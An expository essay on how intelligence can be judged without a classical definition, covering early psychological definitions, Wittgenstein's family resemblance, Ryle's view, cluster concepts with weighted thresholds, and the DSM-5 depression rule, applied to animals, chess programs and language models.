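# Judging intelligence without a definition: family resemblance, cluster concepts and prototypes

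## What it means to judge intelligence without a definition

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to think, learn and deal well with new situations. People ascribe it to children, crows and computer programs, although no definition of the word has won general acceptance. The psychologist Robert Sternberg wrote in *The Concept of Intelligence* (2000) that in one sense everyone knows what intelligence is, and in another sense no one does. People use working conceptions of it to make decisions, as when an interviewer chooses whom to hire or a parent judges what a child is ready to learn.

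The lack of a definition does little harm when the cases are familiar, but it matters more with language models. A language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and is then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers, 29% of whom agreed that current language models were intelligent. They answered between November 2024 and January 2025, and later models are more capable than the ones they had in mind. But better models, or better knowledge of them, may not end the disagreement, because two researchers can accept the same facts about a model and still differ over whether to call it intelligent. Another 86 people started the survey but did not finish it, and many of them stopped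 just before the questions about intelligence. Højer and colleagues suspect that even interested researchers find it hard to specify what they mean by intelligence, though people also abandon online surveys for unrelated reasons.

### Classical definitions and their counterexamples

A classical definition gives conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for a word to apply. For example, a triangle is a closed flat figure with three straight sides. Such a definition is too broad if something meets all the conditions but the word does not apply to it, and too narrow if the word applies to something that fails one of them. One clear counterexample of either kind refutes the definition.

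In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a 1921 symposium of psychologists, Colvin defined intelligence as the ability to learn. On his account, people are intelligent to the extent that they have learned, or can learn, to cope with their surroundings. The definition looks too broad. A sea slug learns to stop withdrawing its gill from a harmless touch, and a spam filter learns from the messages its user marks as junk, yet few people would call either of them intelligent. Colvin could reply that the slug has very little intelligence but still has some, since he was willing to credit intelligence to animals that learn only by trial and error. But then the word no longer separates the things people use it to separate. The definition also looks too narrow. Suppose a machine left the factory with all the reasoning powers of a capable adult and no capacity to add to them. It would never have learned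 anything and never would, but it would be odd to deny it intelligence on that ground alone. The example is weakened a little by being imaginary, though a classical definition is supposed to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones.

"The ability to solve new problems" is no better as a definition. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied before, and an immune system can make antibodies against a virus it has never encountered. A defender can add the word "mental", as the German psychologist William Stern did when he defined intelligence as "general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life". That excludes the immune system, but anyone applying the definition must know which processes are mental, which is nearly as hard as the original question. Colvin found Stern's wording somewhat too narrow because it stresses problems. He pointed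 out that the intelligence tests of his day included vocabulary and general information, which call for little ingenuity.

A definition that drops the problems and keeps only adaptation to the environment is too broad. It would count ants, bees and wasps as intelligent, though Colvin observed that they are well adapted almost entirely by instinct. The psychologist Ernst Meumann also objected that Stern's formula gives no way to judge the value of different kinds of adaptation, and Lewis Terman cited him with approval in the same symposium.

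One way around the lack of a definition is to rely on tests. In 1923 Edwin Boring proposed, half in jest, that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Terman (1921), in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, had already warned against defining it solely by the ability to pass a given scale. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in the encyclopedia article *Intelligence*, add that Boring's formula wrongly implies that the tests are perfectly accurate. The formula also cannot be used to judge the intelligence of a crow, because crows cannot take the tests.

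Some psychologists still think that a good definition is within reach. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, argue that without agreed definitions, a science splits into separate research efforts whose results can't be combined. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual-cognitive" processes. Their definition of artificial intelligence is the same, except that computational algorithms replace those processes. A researcher who wants to build a test may well adopt this approach, but it doesn't fully capture the ordinary meaning of the word. The crow is neither a human nor an artificial system, so neither version covers it. The calculator doing a multiplication no one has done before would again count as intelligent, unless someone explains what makes a goal novel. Gignac and Szodorai conclude that AI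 systems have shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that there is much less evidence of intelligence, because they doubt that the tasks were new to the systems. They were judging the systems of early 2024, and because their definition depends on novelty, the verdict can change with each generation of models.

### What the experts answered in 1921 and 1986

The 1921 symposium appeared in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*, with contributions from fourteen leading investigators. Their definitions of intelligence differed widely. Terman defined it as abstract thinking, Herbert Woodrow as the capacity to acquire capacity, and Rudolf Pintner as the ability to adapt adequately to relatively new situations in life. Thurstone, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, gave the most unusual definition, the capacity to hold back an instinctive response while it is still forming and modify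 it in light of something imagined. These differences affect what counts as intelligent. A squirrel that learns its way to a bird feeder has some intelligence by Colvin's standard but probably none by Terman's.

Sixty-five years later, Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman put the question to experts again. Gignac and Szodorai note that two dozen experts gave two dozen definitions, and the editors' scheme for sorting them had fifty-five categories or combinations of categories. Some contributors emphasised the nervous system, and others motivation and goals. Anne Anastasi treated intelligence as a quality of behaviour rather than of the individual. Urbina and Dillon suggest that the experts may have disagreed more in the second survey than in the first.

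Still, learning and adapting to the environment were prominent in both symposia, according to *Human Abilities* (Sternberg and Kaufman, 1998), which also reports that metacognition, the ability to understand and control one's own thinking, was a new emphasis in 1986. *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* (Sternberg and Karami, 2021) treats the other abilities as serving adaptation, in that people learn and reason well to meet the demands of their surroundings. Adaptation may be the purpose of intelligence, but that does not define intelligence, because thick fur also helps an animal adapt. A definition would still have to specify which ways of adapting are intelligent.

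Disagreement among experts does not prove that a definition is impossible, since they may not have found it yet. But each popular answer also has counterexamples of the kind described above, and the statements with the most support are not classical definitions. In 1997 Linda Gottfredson published a statement, signed by 52 professors, that describes intelligence as the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, grasp complex ideas and learn quickly and from experience. Gignac and Szodorai complain that such a formula is only a list of examples. That is a fair complaint if one wants necessary and sufficient conditions, but if the word works in some other way, a list on which experts can agree is a reasonable place to start. The American Psychological Association took a similar approach in 1995, in a passage that *Intelligence as a Developing Function* reproduces. The association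 listed several abilities in which people differ, added that a person's performance varies with the occasion, the domain and the criteria of judgment, and described concepts of intelligence as attempts to organise this complex set of phenomena.

People can also agree about cases while disagreeing about definitions. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Thorndike guessed that psychologists sorting human behaviour by whether it mainly involves intellect, character, skill or taste would agree fairly well in about ninety per cent of cases, but would very seldom agree if they tried to make the division absolute. If so, they could use a word like "intellect" without agreeing on its exact boundary.

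### Three other accounts of the word

Many philosophers and psychologists have concluded that "intelligent" has no classical definition and can do without one. They have three main accounts of how we can apply such a word, for example when judging whether a crow is intelligent. On the family-resemblance account, which goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on the word "game", the things a word covers overlap in many ways without sharing any one feature, and we judge the crow by its similarities to things people already call intelligent. On the cluster account, which began with John Searle, we call the crow intelligent if it has enough of the features on a list, though no single feature is necessary. On the prototype account, which Eleanor Rosch developed and Ulric Neisser applied to intelligence, we compare the crow with a summary of a typical or ideal intelligent being. A concept that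 fits any of these accounts can be called a "many-criteria concept". The accounts can give different results for the same bird. A crow that makes tools may closely resemble a chimpanzee and have half the features on the list, but be very different from the prototype if the prototype is a well-read, articulate adult.

### Criteria, clear cases and borderline cases

These accounts share a few terms, which are easier to learn with furniture than with intelligence. A criterion is a feature that counts towards applying a word but doesn't have to be present in every case. Five criteria for "chair" might be a raised seat, a back, legs, room for only one person, and a maker who meant it for sitting on. A kitchen chair has all five. It is a paradigm case, which means that the word clearly applies to it and that people start from it when they judge other things. A bathtub is a negative paradigm case,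 since the word clearly doesn't apply to it.

A threshold is the score, or the number of criteria met, at which we apply the word. Suppose the threshold for "chair" is four out of five. An office chair on a central column has no legs, so it scores four and counts as a chair. But a stool, which has no back, also scores four, and so does a sofa, which has room for several people. Raising the threshold to five excludes all three. No threshold on this simple count matches how people use the word, which suggests either that the list is incomplete or that some criteria should weigh more than others.

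A borderline case is one in which the rules for a word's use do not settle whether it applies, however much is known about the case. The traditional example is "bald". A man with no hair is bald and a man with a hundred thousand hairs is not, but competent speakers hesitate about some men in between. This differs from not knowing whether a man in a hat is bald, which taking off the hat may settle. Counting every hair on a borderline man would still leave the question open. A medical researcher who needs a sharp line can set a threshold of, say, 20,000 hairs. That may be sensible for the study, but a colleague who chose 25,000 would not be making a factual mistake.

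"Intelligent" can be unclear in two ways. It may be uncertain how well a thing must learn to count as learning, just as it is uncertain how little hair makes a person bald. It may also be uncertain how many criteria the thing must meet and which matter most, as with "chair". People may therefore disagree about a language model because they do not know what it can do, such as whether it can plan, and more testing will help with that. But further tests of the same kind will not help if they know what the model can do and disagree about whether it is enough.

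### Classifying and comparing

A concept with many criteria, such as intelligence, can be used to classify or to compare, and the two are easy to confuse. Classifying means deciding whether something is intelligent, while comparing means deciding whether it is more intelligent than something else. We can often compare things without being able to classify them. For example, it may be obvious which of two men with thinning hair is balder but unclear whether either is bald. We can also classify things without comparing them, as when we call a kitchen chair and an armchair both chairs, though few people would say that one is more of a chair than the other.

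When there are several criteria, changing their weights can change a ranking without changing a classification, even when all the scores are known. Suppose that A scores 9 out of 10 for learning and 4 for reasoning, that B scores 6 for each, and that a thing is intelligent if it gets at least half of the available points. With equal weights, A has 13 points out of 20 and B has 12, so both are intelligent and A is ahead. If reasoning counts double, A has 17 points out of 30 and B has 18, so both are still intelligent but B is ahead. Changing the weights can also change a classification without changing a ranking. If C scores 7 for learning and 2 for reasoning, while D scores 5 and 1, C is ahead with any positive weights. With equal weights, C has 9 points out of 20 and falls short of the threshold, but if learning counts double, C has 16 out of 30 and meets it.

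Intelligence is easiest to compare when abilities correlate. Thorndike held that in people they correlate only partly. The child who is best of a thousand at mental multiplication, for example, will not be the best at verbal puzzles. But he thought the correlations were high enough to be useful. A boy who scores at the fifth percentile on a broad set of tests, meaning that about 95% of his age group do better, will rarely be above average over any large area of mental activity. This finding is about people, and the same abilities may not correlate in crows or programs.

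Højer and colleagues faced the difference between the two tasks when they designed their questionnaire. They saw a strong case for treating intelligence as a matter of degree, which they credit to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but they also noted the primatologist Frans de Waal's point that there can be different kinds of cognition that do not form a hierarchy. They therefore asked specifically about current systems based on language models. Respondents could say how strongly they agreed or disagreed that these systems are intelligent, but not how intelligent they thought the systems were. The 29% is a result about classifying, so a researcher in the other 71% could consistently hold that one language model is more intelligent than another.

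## Following similarities from case to case: family resemblance

Wittgenstein set out the idea of family resemblance in a few pages of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a book of numbered remarks published two years after his death. In remark 65 he raises the objection that he has described many small uses of language, which he calls language-games, without ever saying what makes them all language. He admits this, and answers that the things people call language have no one thing in common but share a name because they are related to one another in many different ways.

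### Games, threads and boundaries

Wittgenstein's example is the word "game". Card games share many features with board games, but lack some and add others. Most ball games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it has nobody to beat, and neither does someone playing patience. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of very different kinds. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but takes almost no skill. He advises looking at the games before insisting that they must have something in common because they share a name. When he looks, he finds a network of overlapping, criss-crossing similarities, like those of build, eye colour, gait and temperament among members of a family.

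Wittgenstein thinks "number" works in the same way. People call something new a number because it is directly related to several things already called numbers, and through them indirectly related to the rest. He compares this to spinning a thread, which gets its strength from the overlap of many fibres, even if no single fibre runs its whole length. A critic could create a common feature by joining all the features with "or", so that a game is anything with this set of features or that set. Wittgenstein calls this playing with words, like saying that something runs through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres.

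Nobody has drawn a sharp boundary around what counts as a game, but people use the word without difficulty, just as they could measure a field in paces before anyone fixed the pace at 75 centimetres. Anyone can draw a boundary for a special purpose, as a council might when it decides which clubs may apply for a sports grant. Wittgenstein says that drawing a sharp line produces a new concept, which is akin to the old one but not the same. A psychologist who defines intelligence in order to build a test likewise produces a new concept akin to the ordinary one.

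People can still misapply a concept that has no boundary. Suppose a man asks a friend to show the children a game, and the friend teaches them to gamble with dice. The man can fairly object that he did not mean that sort of game, even if he had not thought of dice when he asked.

### Two patterns of overlap

Suppose five things have the features ABCD, BCDE, CDEF, DEFG and EFGH, where each letter stands for a feature. Adjacent things share three features, things two steps apart share two, things three steps apart share one, and the first and last share none. If a word applies to the first thing, and sharing three features is enough to extend the word from one thing to the next, then it extends to the last thing in four steps.

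The philosopher Renford Bambrough used a different pattern in an influential 1960 paper, which *Family resemblance and the problem of universals* (Hommen, 2025) re-examines. Bambrough's five things are ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE and BCDE. No feature is present in all of them, but any two share three features, and a simple rule picks out the whole group, since every member has at least four of the five features. That is close to a list of criteria with a threshold. The chain has no such rule, and a word that works like the chain is much less informative. Someone who hears that a thing belongs to Bambrough's group can guess that it has feature A and be right four times out of five. For the chain, the same guess is right only once in five.

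### From a competent adult to a language model

Applying the method to intelligence means starting from a paradigm case, a competent adult, and moving to other things one at a time. The table uses seven rough features only as an illustration, and several of its entries are debatable.

| Feature | Adult | Chimpanzee | Octopus | Chess program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Uses language | yes | no | no | no | yes |
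| B. Handles abstract problems | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| C. Does many kinds of task | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| D. Looks ahead before acting | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| E. Learns throughout its life | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| F. Handles objects with its own body | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| G. Looks after its own needs | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Unlike the adult, the chimpanzee cannot hold a conversation or do much abstract thinking. But it can strip a twig and carry it to a termite mound to fish for insects, and it learns from what happens there. It has five of the adult's seven features. The octopus lacks some of the chimpanzee's abilities, as well as its rich social life, which is not in the table. But it can learn to open a jar, and some octopuses carry coconut shells to hide under later. It shares four features with the chimpanzee.

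The step from the octopus to a chess program is much larger. The program has no body or needs, does only one thing, and resembles the octopus only in choosing actions by their expected consequences. Some people may find that too little to justify the step, but the program can also be compared directly with the adult, who plays chess and thinks about abstract positions too. The language model shares two features with the chess program and has two that the adult has but the program lacks, language and a wide range of tasks.

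The octopus and the language model each share four features with the adult but only one with each other, so the cases do not form a single line leading away from the adult. The similarities criss-cross, as Wittgenstein said they would, and the cases stay connected even if one similarity is weak.

All five things in the table look ahead, but looking ahead cannot be what makes them intelligent. A satellite navigation system works out a whole route before the car moves, and few people call it intelligent. Some people with damage to the front of the brain plan very badly but converse, remember and solve puzzles well, and nobody would stop calling them intelligent for that reason alone. Bambrough argued more generally that even if every actual instance of a concept happened to share a feature, the word need not apply because of that feature, since it might also apply to possible things that lack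 it.

### Intelligence as a manner of acting

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, a contemporary of Wittgenstein, reached a related view by a different route. *The Concept of Mind* (1949) describes "intelligence" as the surname of a family of concepts that includes "clever", "methodical", "witty", "prudent" and "observant". People show these qualities in joking, fishing, arguing and climbing, and no single kind of action is the exercise of intelligence in the way that baking is the exercise of a baker's trade. For Ryle, intelligence lies in how a person does these things, in being ready to notice and correct his lapses, to repeat and improve on what worked, and to learn from other people's examples.

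Ryle argues against the theory that an act is intelligent because a separate act of thinking precedes and steers it. That thinking can also be clever or stupid. If clever thinking had to be preceded by other clever thinking, that would need still earlier thinking, and so on, so nobody could ever begin. He concludes that doing something intelligently means doing one thing in a certain manner, not doing two things.

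Good results are not enough either. A clock keeps good time and a trained seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but we credit the people responsible for them. A single good performance is also weak evidence of intelligence. A drunk chess player may happen to make the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. Spectators attribute it to luck if most of his other moves break the rules or have no point, if he would not make the move again in the same position, and if he cannot explain it. Ryle therefore looks at what a person can and would do on many different occasions.

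A chess program does well on part of this test. It follows the rules, responds to the position, and reliably finds good moves. But an ordinary chess program cannot explain its moves, and if it plays its thousandth game exactly as it played its first, it lacks what Ryle thought essential to intelligent practice, that each performance is modified by earlier ones. Perhaps the credit belongs to its programmers, as with the clock. That is harder to accept when the program can beat all of them, but a crane can also lift more than the people who built it.

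Philosophers call a concept of this kind polymorphous, meaning that it takes many forms. Urmson (1970), in *Polymorphous concepts*, gives the example of work. Only some work needs tools, and an artist's model may be paid to sleep. A policeman can be working his beat while doing only what he might do on an off-duty stroll along the same streets. Farming and playing are also polymorphous, but boxing and picking apples hardly are.

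The computer scientist and philosopher Aaron Sloman distinguishes this from family resemblance. *Family Resemblance vs. Polymorphism* (Sloman, 2011) compares Wittgenstein's idea with Ryle's and with polymorphism in computer science and mathematics. In programming, a polymorphic procedure accepts different types of input. For example, a sorting procedure may put numbers in order of size and names in alphabetical order. The details differ, but both jobs follow the same general pattern of comparing items and then arranging them. Games need not share any such pattern, however abstractly one describes them.

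The difference affects how one judges a new case. If "intelligent" is polymorphous in the programming sense, one asks what the general pattern requires of this kind of thing. An octopus working at a jar and a program checking a proof correct mistakes differently, but both may be meeting the same demand. If "intelligent" is a family-resemblance word, there is no such demand to work out, and one can only look for similarities to things already called intelligent. Ryle's word "manner" suggests a general pattern. Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, adds that ordinary concepts of mind are cluster concepts that also tacitly presuppose some organisation of a thing's internal processes.

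Even a polymorphous concept may have a short list of marks. Ira Altman, in a paper for the 20th World Congress of Philosophy that is also called *The Concept of Intelligence*, objects that Ryle confuses the kinds of action that can show intelligence, which are countless, with the ways of acting intelligently, which need not be. Altman lists five such ways: correcting oneself, inventing, having many routines, transferring a routine to a new task, and a sudden improvement in learning. He takes any one of them to be enough for intelligence. That standard seems too low, since even a spam filter can improve suddenly.

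### Wittgenstein on thinking machines

Wittgenstein asked whether a machine could think, though he had no theory of artificial intelligence. In remark 281 of the *Philosophical Investigations* he writes that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees, or is conscious. In remark 359 he asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and observes that the human body comes as close as possible to being such a machine. When an imagined speaker protests that a machine surely cannot think, Wittgenstein asks whether that is an empirical statement and answers no. We say only of a human being "and what is like one that it thinks", though we also say it of dolls and spirits.

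These remarks are about thinking and sensation, not intelligence, but they rely on likeness to a human being, as did the earlier series of comparisons that began with the adult. They do not specify how much likeness is needed, or in what respect. A reader who stresses "living" will exclude language models, while one who stresses "behaves like" has a reason to apply at least the word "thinks" to some of them.

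Penco (2024) reports in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence* that readers have disagreed about whether Wittgenstein's remarks count against AI. Hubert Dreyfus used them against AI, arguing that nobody can program a form of life, Wittgenstein's term for the shared activities that a language is part of. Casey reconstructed an argument from remark 360: we can say "thinks" only of human beings and what is sufficiently like them, machines are not sufficiently like them, so we cannot say it of machines. Casey pointed out that the argument excludes all machines only if no machine could ever be sufficiently like us. That is hard to know in advance, and if the premise is only about the machines of one period, new machines can make it false.

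Penco sides with those who find Wittgenstein compatible with AI. He cites Wittgenstein's later remark that thinking is a "fluid concept", and he notes that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used family resemblance in 1974 to introduce "frames", structures that store what is normally true of a situation or thing and allow for exceptions. A frame for "chair" lists four legs as the default but can be adjusted for a chair with one. But representing concepts in Wittgenstein's way does not by itself make a program intelligent, and Penco also thinks that Wittgenstein's remarks on context give us reason not to equate artificial and human intelligence too easily.

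### Where the chain stops

Everything resembles everything else in some respect, so it is not clear why a chain of resemblances should ever end. A language model predicts the next word, and so does the keyboard of an old mobile phone. A printed table of common word pairs lets a person do the same by hand. The table is a list on paper, and so is a telephone directory. If we call the language model intelligent and extend the word to each thing that resembles the last, we end up calling the telephone directory intelligent.

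Hommen discusses this objection as the problem of wide-open texture, a name that comes from Robert Richman's work. Stock traders, like poker players, use real money, which Monopoly players do not, but that does not make stock trading a game. Something has to determine which similarities matter, and counting them will not help, because Wittgenstein's account allows a full member of the family to share one feature with one other member and none with the rest.

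Bambrough's partial answer is that games do have something in common, namely that they are games, and that people overlook this because it is too obvious. Critics found this trivial, but Hommen defends it with other remarks of Wittgenstein's. Someone can see that two people are related without being able to say how they are alike, and someone else may draw both faces accurately and miss the likeness. So the likeness need not be made up of separate features, and the problem of choosing the right ones does not arise. This may well describe how people recognise a game, but it doesn't help when two careful observers look at a language model and only one of them sees the likeness.

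A more useful reply is that a concept has neighbours. In a 1974 essay, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn imagined a boy learning to recognise swans, geese and ducks on a walk through a zoo. His father shows him swans and corrects him when he calls a goose a swan, so the boy learns both what swans have in common and what sets them apart from the other birds. He doesn't need a definition as long as there is a gap between the kinds.

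To apply the reply to the lettered chain, suppose that the word's paradigm case is ABCD and a rival word's is FGHI. CDEF shares two features with the first paradigm and one with the second, so the original word still applies. DEFG shares one with the first and two with the second, so the rival word applies instead, although DEFG is only one step from CDEF. Similarly, the telephone directory is much more like the things we call lists than like a competent adult. Wittgenstein raises a similar possibility in remark 385. He imagines a tribe that calculates only in the head, and asks whether we would still call this calculating or whether the phenomena "gravitate towards another paradigm".

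This stops the chain, but only by abandoning the rule that one close neighbour is enough. We must now compare each new thing with clear cases. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed Wittgenstein's idea in the same way.

The traditional rivals to intelligence are chance, reflex, habit, instinct and tropism, an automatic turning towards or away from something, as when a plant turns towards light. Altman describes an account in which we judge an act intelligent once we have ruled these out. He adds that they all belong to a context of means and ends. He needs this condition because a stone rolling downhill is not acting from habit or instinct either. The contrasts work well for a wasp or a sleepy driver. They are less useful for a language model, because people developed them for living things, and a model's answer to a hard question is not clearly a case of any of them. Someone who proposes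 a new rival, such as recitation from memory, has to show that the model's behaviour is closer to that than to intelligence.

### A common feature below the surface

The American philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum made a different objection in a 1965 article on generalising about the arts. He took the comparison with families literally. Two people may look alike, but they have a family resemblance only if they are related, and nobody can see common descent in their faces. In the same way, a woman telling fortunes with cards may look just like a woman playing patience, but only the second is playing a game. Mandelbaum suggested that games might share a purpose, such as absorbing players or spectators without any practical aim. Readers who followed Wittgenstein's advice to look at games may have missed such a purpose because they looked only at visible features.

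The objection defeats the hasty argument that things have no common feature because we can't find one in how they look or behave. Intelligence might depend on some process, not yet described, that people, chimpanzees and octopuses share. Human and octopus brains might have come to work on the same principle independently. They could not have inherited a shared brain plan from a clever ancestor, because their last common ancestor was a simple creature that lived more than 500 million years ago.

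Bambrough also denied that what games have in common is deeply hidden. People taught and used the word "game" without knowing of any hidden feature, so their use of it did not depend on such knowledge. A defender of Mandelbaum can reply that people also used the word "water" correctly for thousands of years before chemists discovered what water is made of, and that people now go by chemistry when it conflicts with appearances.

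The word "intelligent" may be more like "game" than like "water". Suppose scientists found a single process in every intelligent animal, and then found that language models lack it. Some people would conclude that the models had never been intelligent, and others that there is more than one way to be intelligent. If competent speakers who knew all the facts could disagree like this, the word's present meaning does not commit them to following the hidden process. This is a guess about what people would say, but it fits how they already talk about chess programs, which they still disagree about calling intelligent even though the programs' workings are known. Mandelbaum leaves open that a common feature exists, but he does not show that the meaning of the word already depends on one.

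### Permission to extend a word

In an earlier text that Hommen quotes, Wittgenstein lists the cardinal, rational, irrational and complex numbers and says that it "depends on us" whether we call further constructions numbers because of their similarities to these, or draw a boundary. The similarities make extending the term reasonable but not required.

The same goes for intelligence. Someone who calls a language model intelligent can name what it shares with the adult, so they are not misusing the word or speaking only in metaphor. Someone who applies the word to the octopus but not to the model can point out that the model lacks a body, needs and lifelong learning. Neither has overlooked a similarity, and the method has no rule for deciding between them. A definition, by contrast, would require anyone who accepted it to apply the word to whatever met its conditions.

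The method can still expose an arbitrary judgment. In the table above, the language model has both of the chess program's features and two more, so someone who calls the chess program intelligent but not the language model should be able to explain why. They might say that the chess program is more reliable, or that the language model's breadth comes from imitating human writing. Other people could understand and examine either reason. If they could give no reason, their judgment would be hard to take seriously.

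If the facts don't settle which cases a concept covers, somebody has to decide. In *On Travelling Concepts*, Stokhof (2025) examines conceptual engineering, the project of designing better concepts, and asks who has the authority to prescribe a concept and how its designers would get anyone to use it. He prefers a view inspired by Wittgenstein that allows many conceptual structures without treating them all as equally good, and he illustrates it with the dispute over whether generative AI understands. His questions also apply to "intelligent". A laboratory, a court and a school may each have a good reason to apply the word differently, and none of them can decide how everyone else should use it.

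## Counting and weighing criteria: cluster concepts

Family resemblance leaves people free to extend a word or not. Someone who wants a rule can instead list the features that matter and ask whether a thing has enough of them. This idea became prominent through a theory of proper names that the American philosopher John Searle presented in his 1958 article "Proper Names". On an older theory, usually credited to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name such as "Aristotle" stands for one description, such as "the teacher of Alexander the Great". But if historians discovered that someone else had taught Alexander, they would not conclude that Aristotle had never existed. Searle proposed that the name refers to whoever fits "a sufficient but so far unspecified number" of the statements that its users regard as essential and established facts about Aristotle.

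Searle thought this looseness was useful, because people could hardly talk about Aristotle if they first had to agree on exactly which facts make someone Aristotle. Zvolenszky (2012), in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity, and Proper Names*, argues that textbooks have replaced his view with a cruder one, in which the descriptions are the meaning of the name. In Searle's own version, a speaker who mentions Aristotle usually takes the descriptions for granted without asserting them. Both versions use the idea of fitting enough of the descriptions on a list, which other philosophers soon applied to general words.

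### From names to general words

Douglas Gasking, a philosopher at Melbourne, took up the idea in a 1960 article called "Clusters". Ward, in *William Whewell, Cluster Theorist of Kinds*, finds an earlier cluster theory of natural kinds in the work of Whewell, who died in 1866.

In "The Analytic and the Synthetic" (1962), Hilary Putnam imagined listing the attributes of a normal man and asking, for each one, whether there could be a man without it. The answer might be yes every time, but the attributes together would still give the word "man" a meaning. Putnam thought many scientific terms work similarly, with laws in place of attributes, and he called them law-cluster concepts. "Energy", for example, appears in many physical laws. When Einstein's theory replaced the old formula for kinetic energy, physicists gave up one of those laws but kept talking about the same thing, because most of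 the others still held. In "Is Semantics Possible?" (1970), Putnam allowed that a few general names, such as "bachelor", have an explicit definition, but he thought the overwhelming majority do not.

Berys Gaut gave the account a more exact form in "'Art' as a Cluster Concept" (2000). Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, set out his conditions. There must be properties that count towards a thing's falling under the concept, and they must do so as a matter of conceptual necessity, not because of some statistical link. In addition:

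1. If a thing has all the properties, the concept applies to it.
2. Some smaller selections of the properties are also sufficient, though it may be indeterminate whether a particular selection is.
3. No single property is necessary.
4. Anything that falls under the concept has at least one of the properties.

Gaut suggested ten properties for art: beauty or a similar aesthetic quality, expression of emotion, intellectual challenge, a complex and coherent form, the capacity to convey complex meanings, an individual point of view, creative imagination, a high degree of skill, membership of an established art form, and an intention to make art. Ancient Egyptian art lacks the individual point of view, the intellectual challenge and the artistic intention, but it has most of the other properties, and people count it as art. Gaut allowed one exception to the third condition. Longworth and Scarantino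 report the exception as being the product of an action, while Fokt reports it as being an artifact.

### A weighted sum and a threshold

Gaut did not specify how many properties are enough or whether some count for more than others. Saul Kripke, whose 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity* contain the best-known attack on the cluster theory of names, described the procedure as a vote. Every property could count equally, but he found it more plausible to give them different weights, as a corporation gives more votes to shareholders with more stock. Some properties would have no weight, like shareholders whose stock carries no vote.

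As a rule, this is simple. Give each criterion a weight *w*, and let *x* be 1 if the thing meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The word applies if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ ≥ *T*,

where *T* is the threshold. The table applies the rule to three cases with a threshold of 6. The criteria, weights and entries are only illustrative, and surveys of what people mean by intelligence would give a better list.

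| Criterion | Weight | Crow | Spam filter | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from experience | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Solves new problems | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Plans ahead | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Uses language | 2 | no | no | no |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **3** | **5** |

With these fixed weights, the crow is intelligent and the other two are not. Anyone who accepts the weights and the entries must reach the same result.

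Few people would insist on weights as exact as these. Suppose they agree only that solving new problems deserves a weight between 2 and 4, and keep everything else the same. The crow then scores between 7 and 9 and passes with any weight in that range. The spam filter scores 3 and always fails. The chess program scores between 4 and 6, so it passes with some acceptable weights and fails with others, which makes it a borderline case. Vague weights therefore still decide many cases, and they show which cases depend on the exact weight chosen.

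A third version adds a required core of one or more criteria. If learning is required, this chess program fails however much weight problem-solving gets. A plain sum can also make a criterion necessary, even unintentionally, if the weights of all the others add up to less than the threshold. If the threshold in the table rises to 8, nothing can pass without both learning and solving new problems, since without either one the other three criteria add up to only 7. At a threshold of 10, all four criteria are necessary, and the rule becomes a classical definition.

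### How the rule works in diagnosing depression

Psychiatrists use a rule of this general kind to diagnose major depression. The current edition of the American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, lists nine symptoms, which Eiko Fried and Randolph Nesse set out in *Depression sum-scores don't add up* (2015):

1. low mood
2. loss of interest or pleasure
3. a change in weight or appetite
4. sleeping too little or too much
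5. physical agitation or slowing
6. fatigue
7. feelings of worthlessness or guilt
8. trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
9. recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

A patient must have at least five of these during the same two weeks, including at least one of the first two. The clinician must also find significant distress or impairment and rule out certain other causes.

A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. There are 256 ways to have five or more of the symptoms, but 29 of them include neither low mood nor loss of interest, which leaves 227 ways to qualify. Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried (2021), in *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*, cite a study of 1,566 psychiatric outpatients that found 170 of the 227.

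No choice of weights can turn this rule into a single sum. The rule treats the seven other symptoms alike, so each can count for one point. A patient with all seven but neither core symptom must fail, so the threshold is above 7. A patient with low mood and four of the seven must pass, so low mood is worth more than 3 points, and the same goes for loss of interest. But then a patient with both core symptoms and two others would score higher than the patient with low mood and four others, and would wrongly pass with only four symptoms. The requirement of a core symptom therefore has to be a separate condition.

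The rule settles cases that people might otherwise argue about at length. Suppose Anna has low mood, poor appetite, insomnia, agitation and fatigue. Ben has lost interest in everything and has fatigue, guilt, poor concentration and thoughts of death. Both qualify, although fatigue is the only symptom they share. They must share at least one, because any two sets of five symptoms chosen from nine overlap. When a rule requires *k* of *n* criteria, two things that pass must share at least 2*k* − *n* of them. If that number is zero or less, they may share none. Fokt points out that, on Gaut's account, two works of art may have no relevant property in common.

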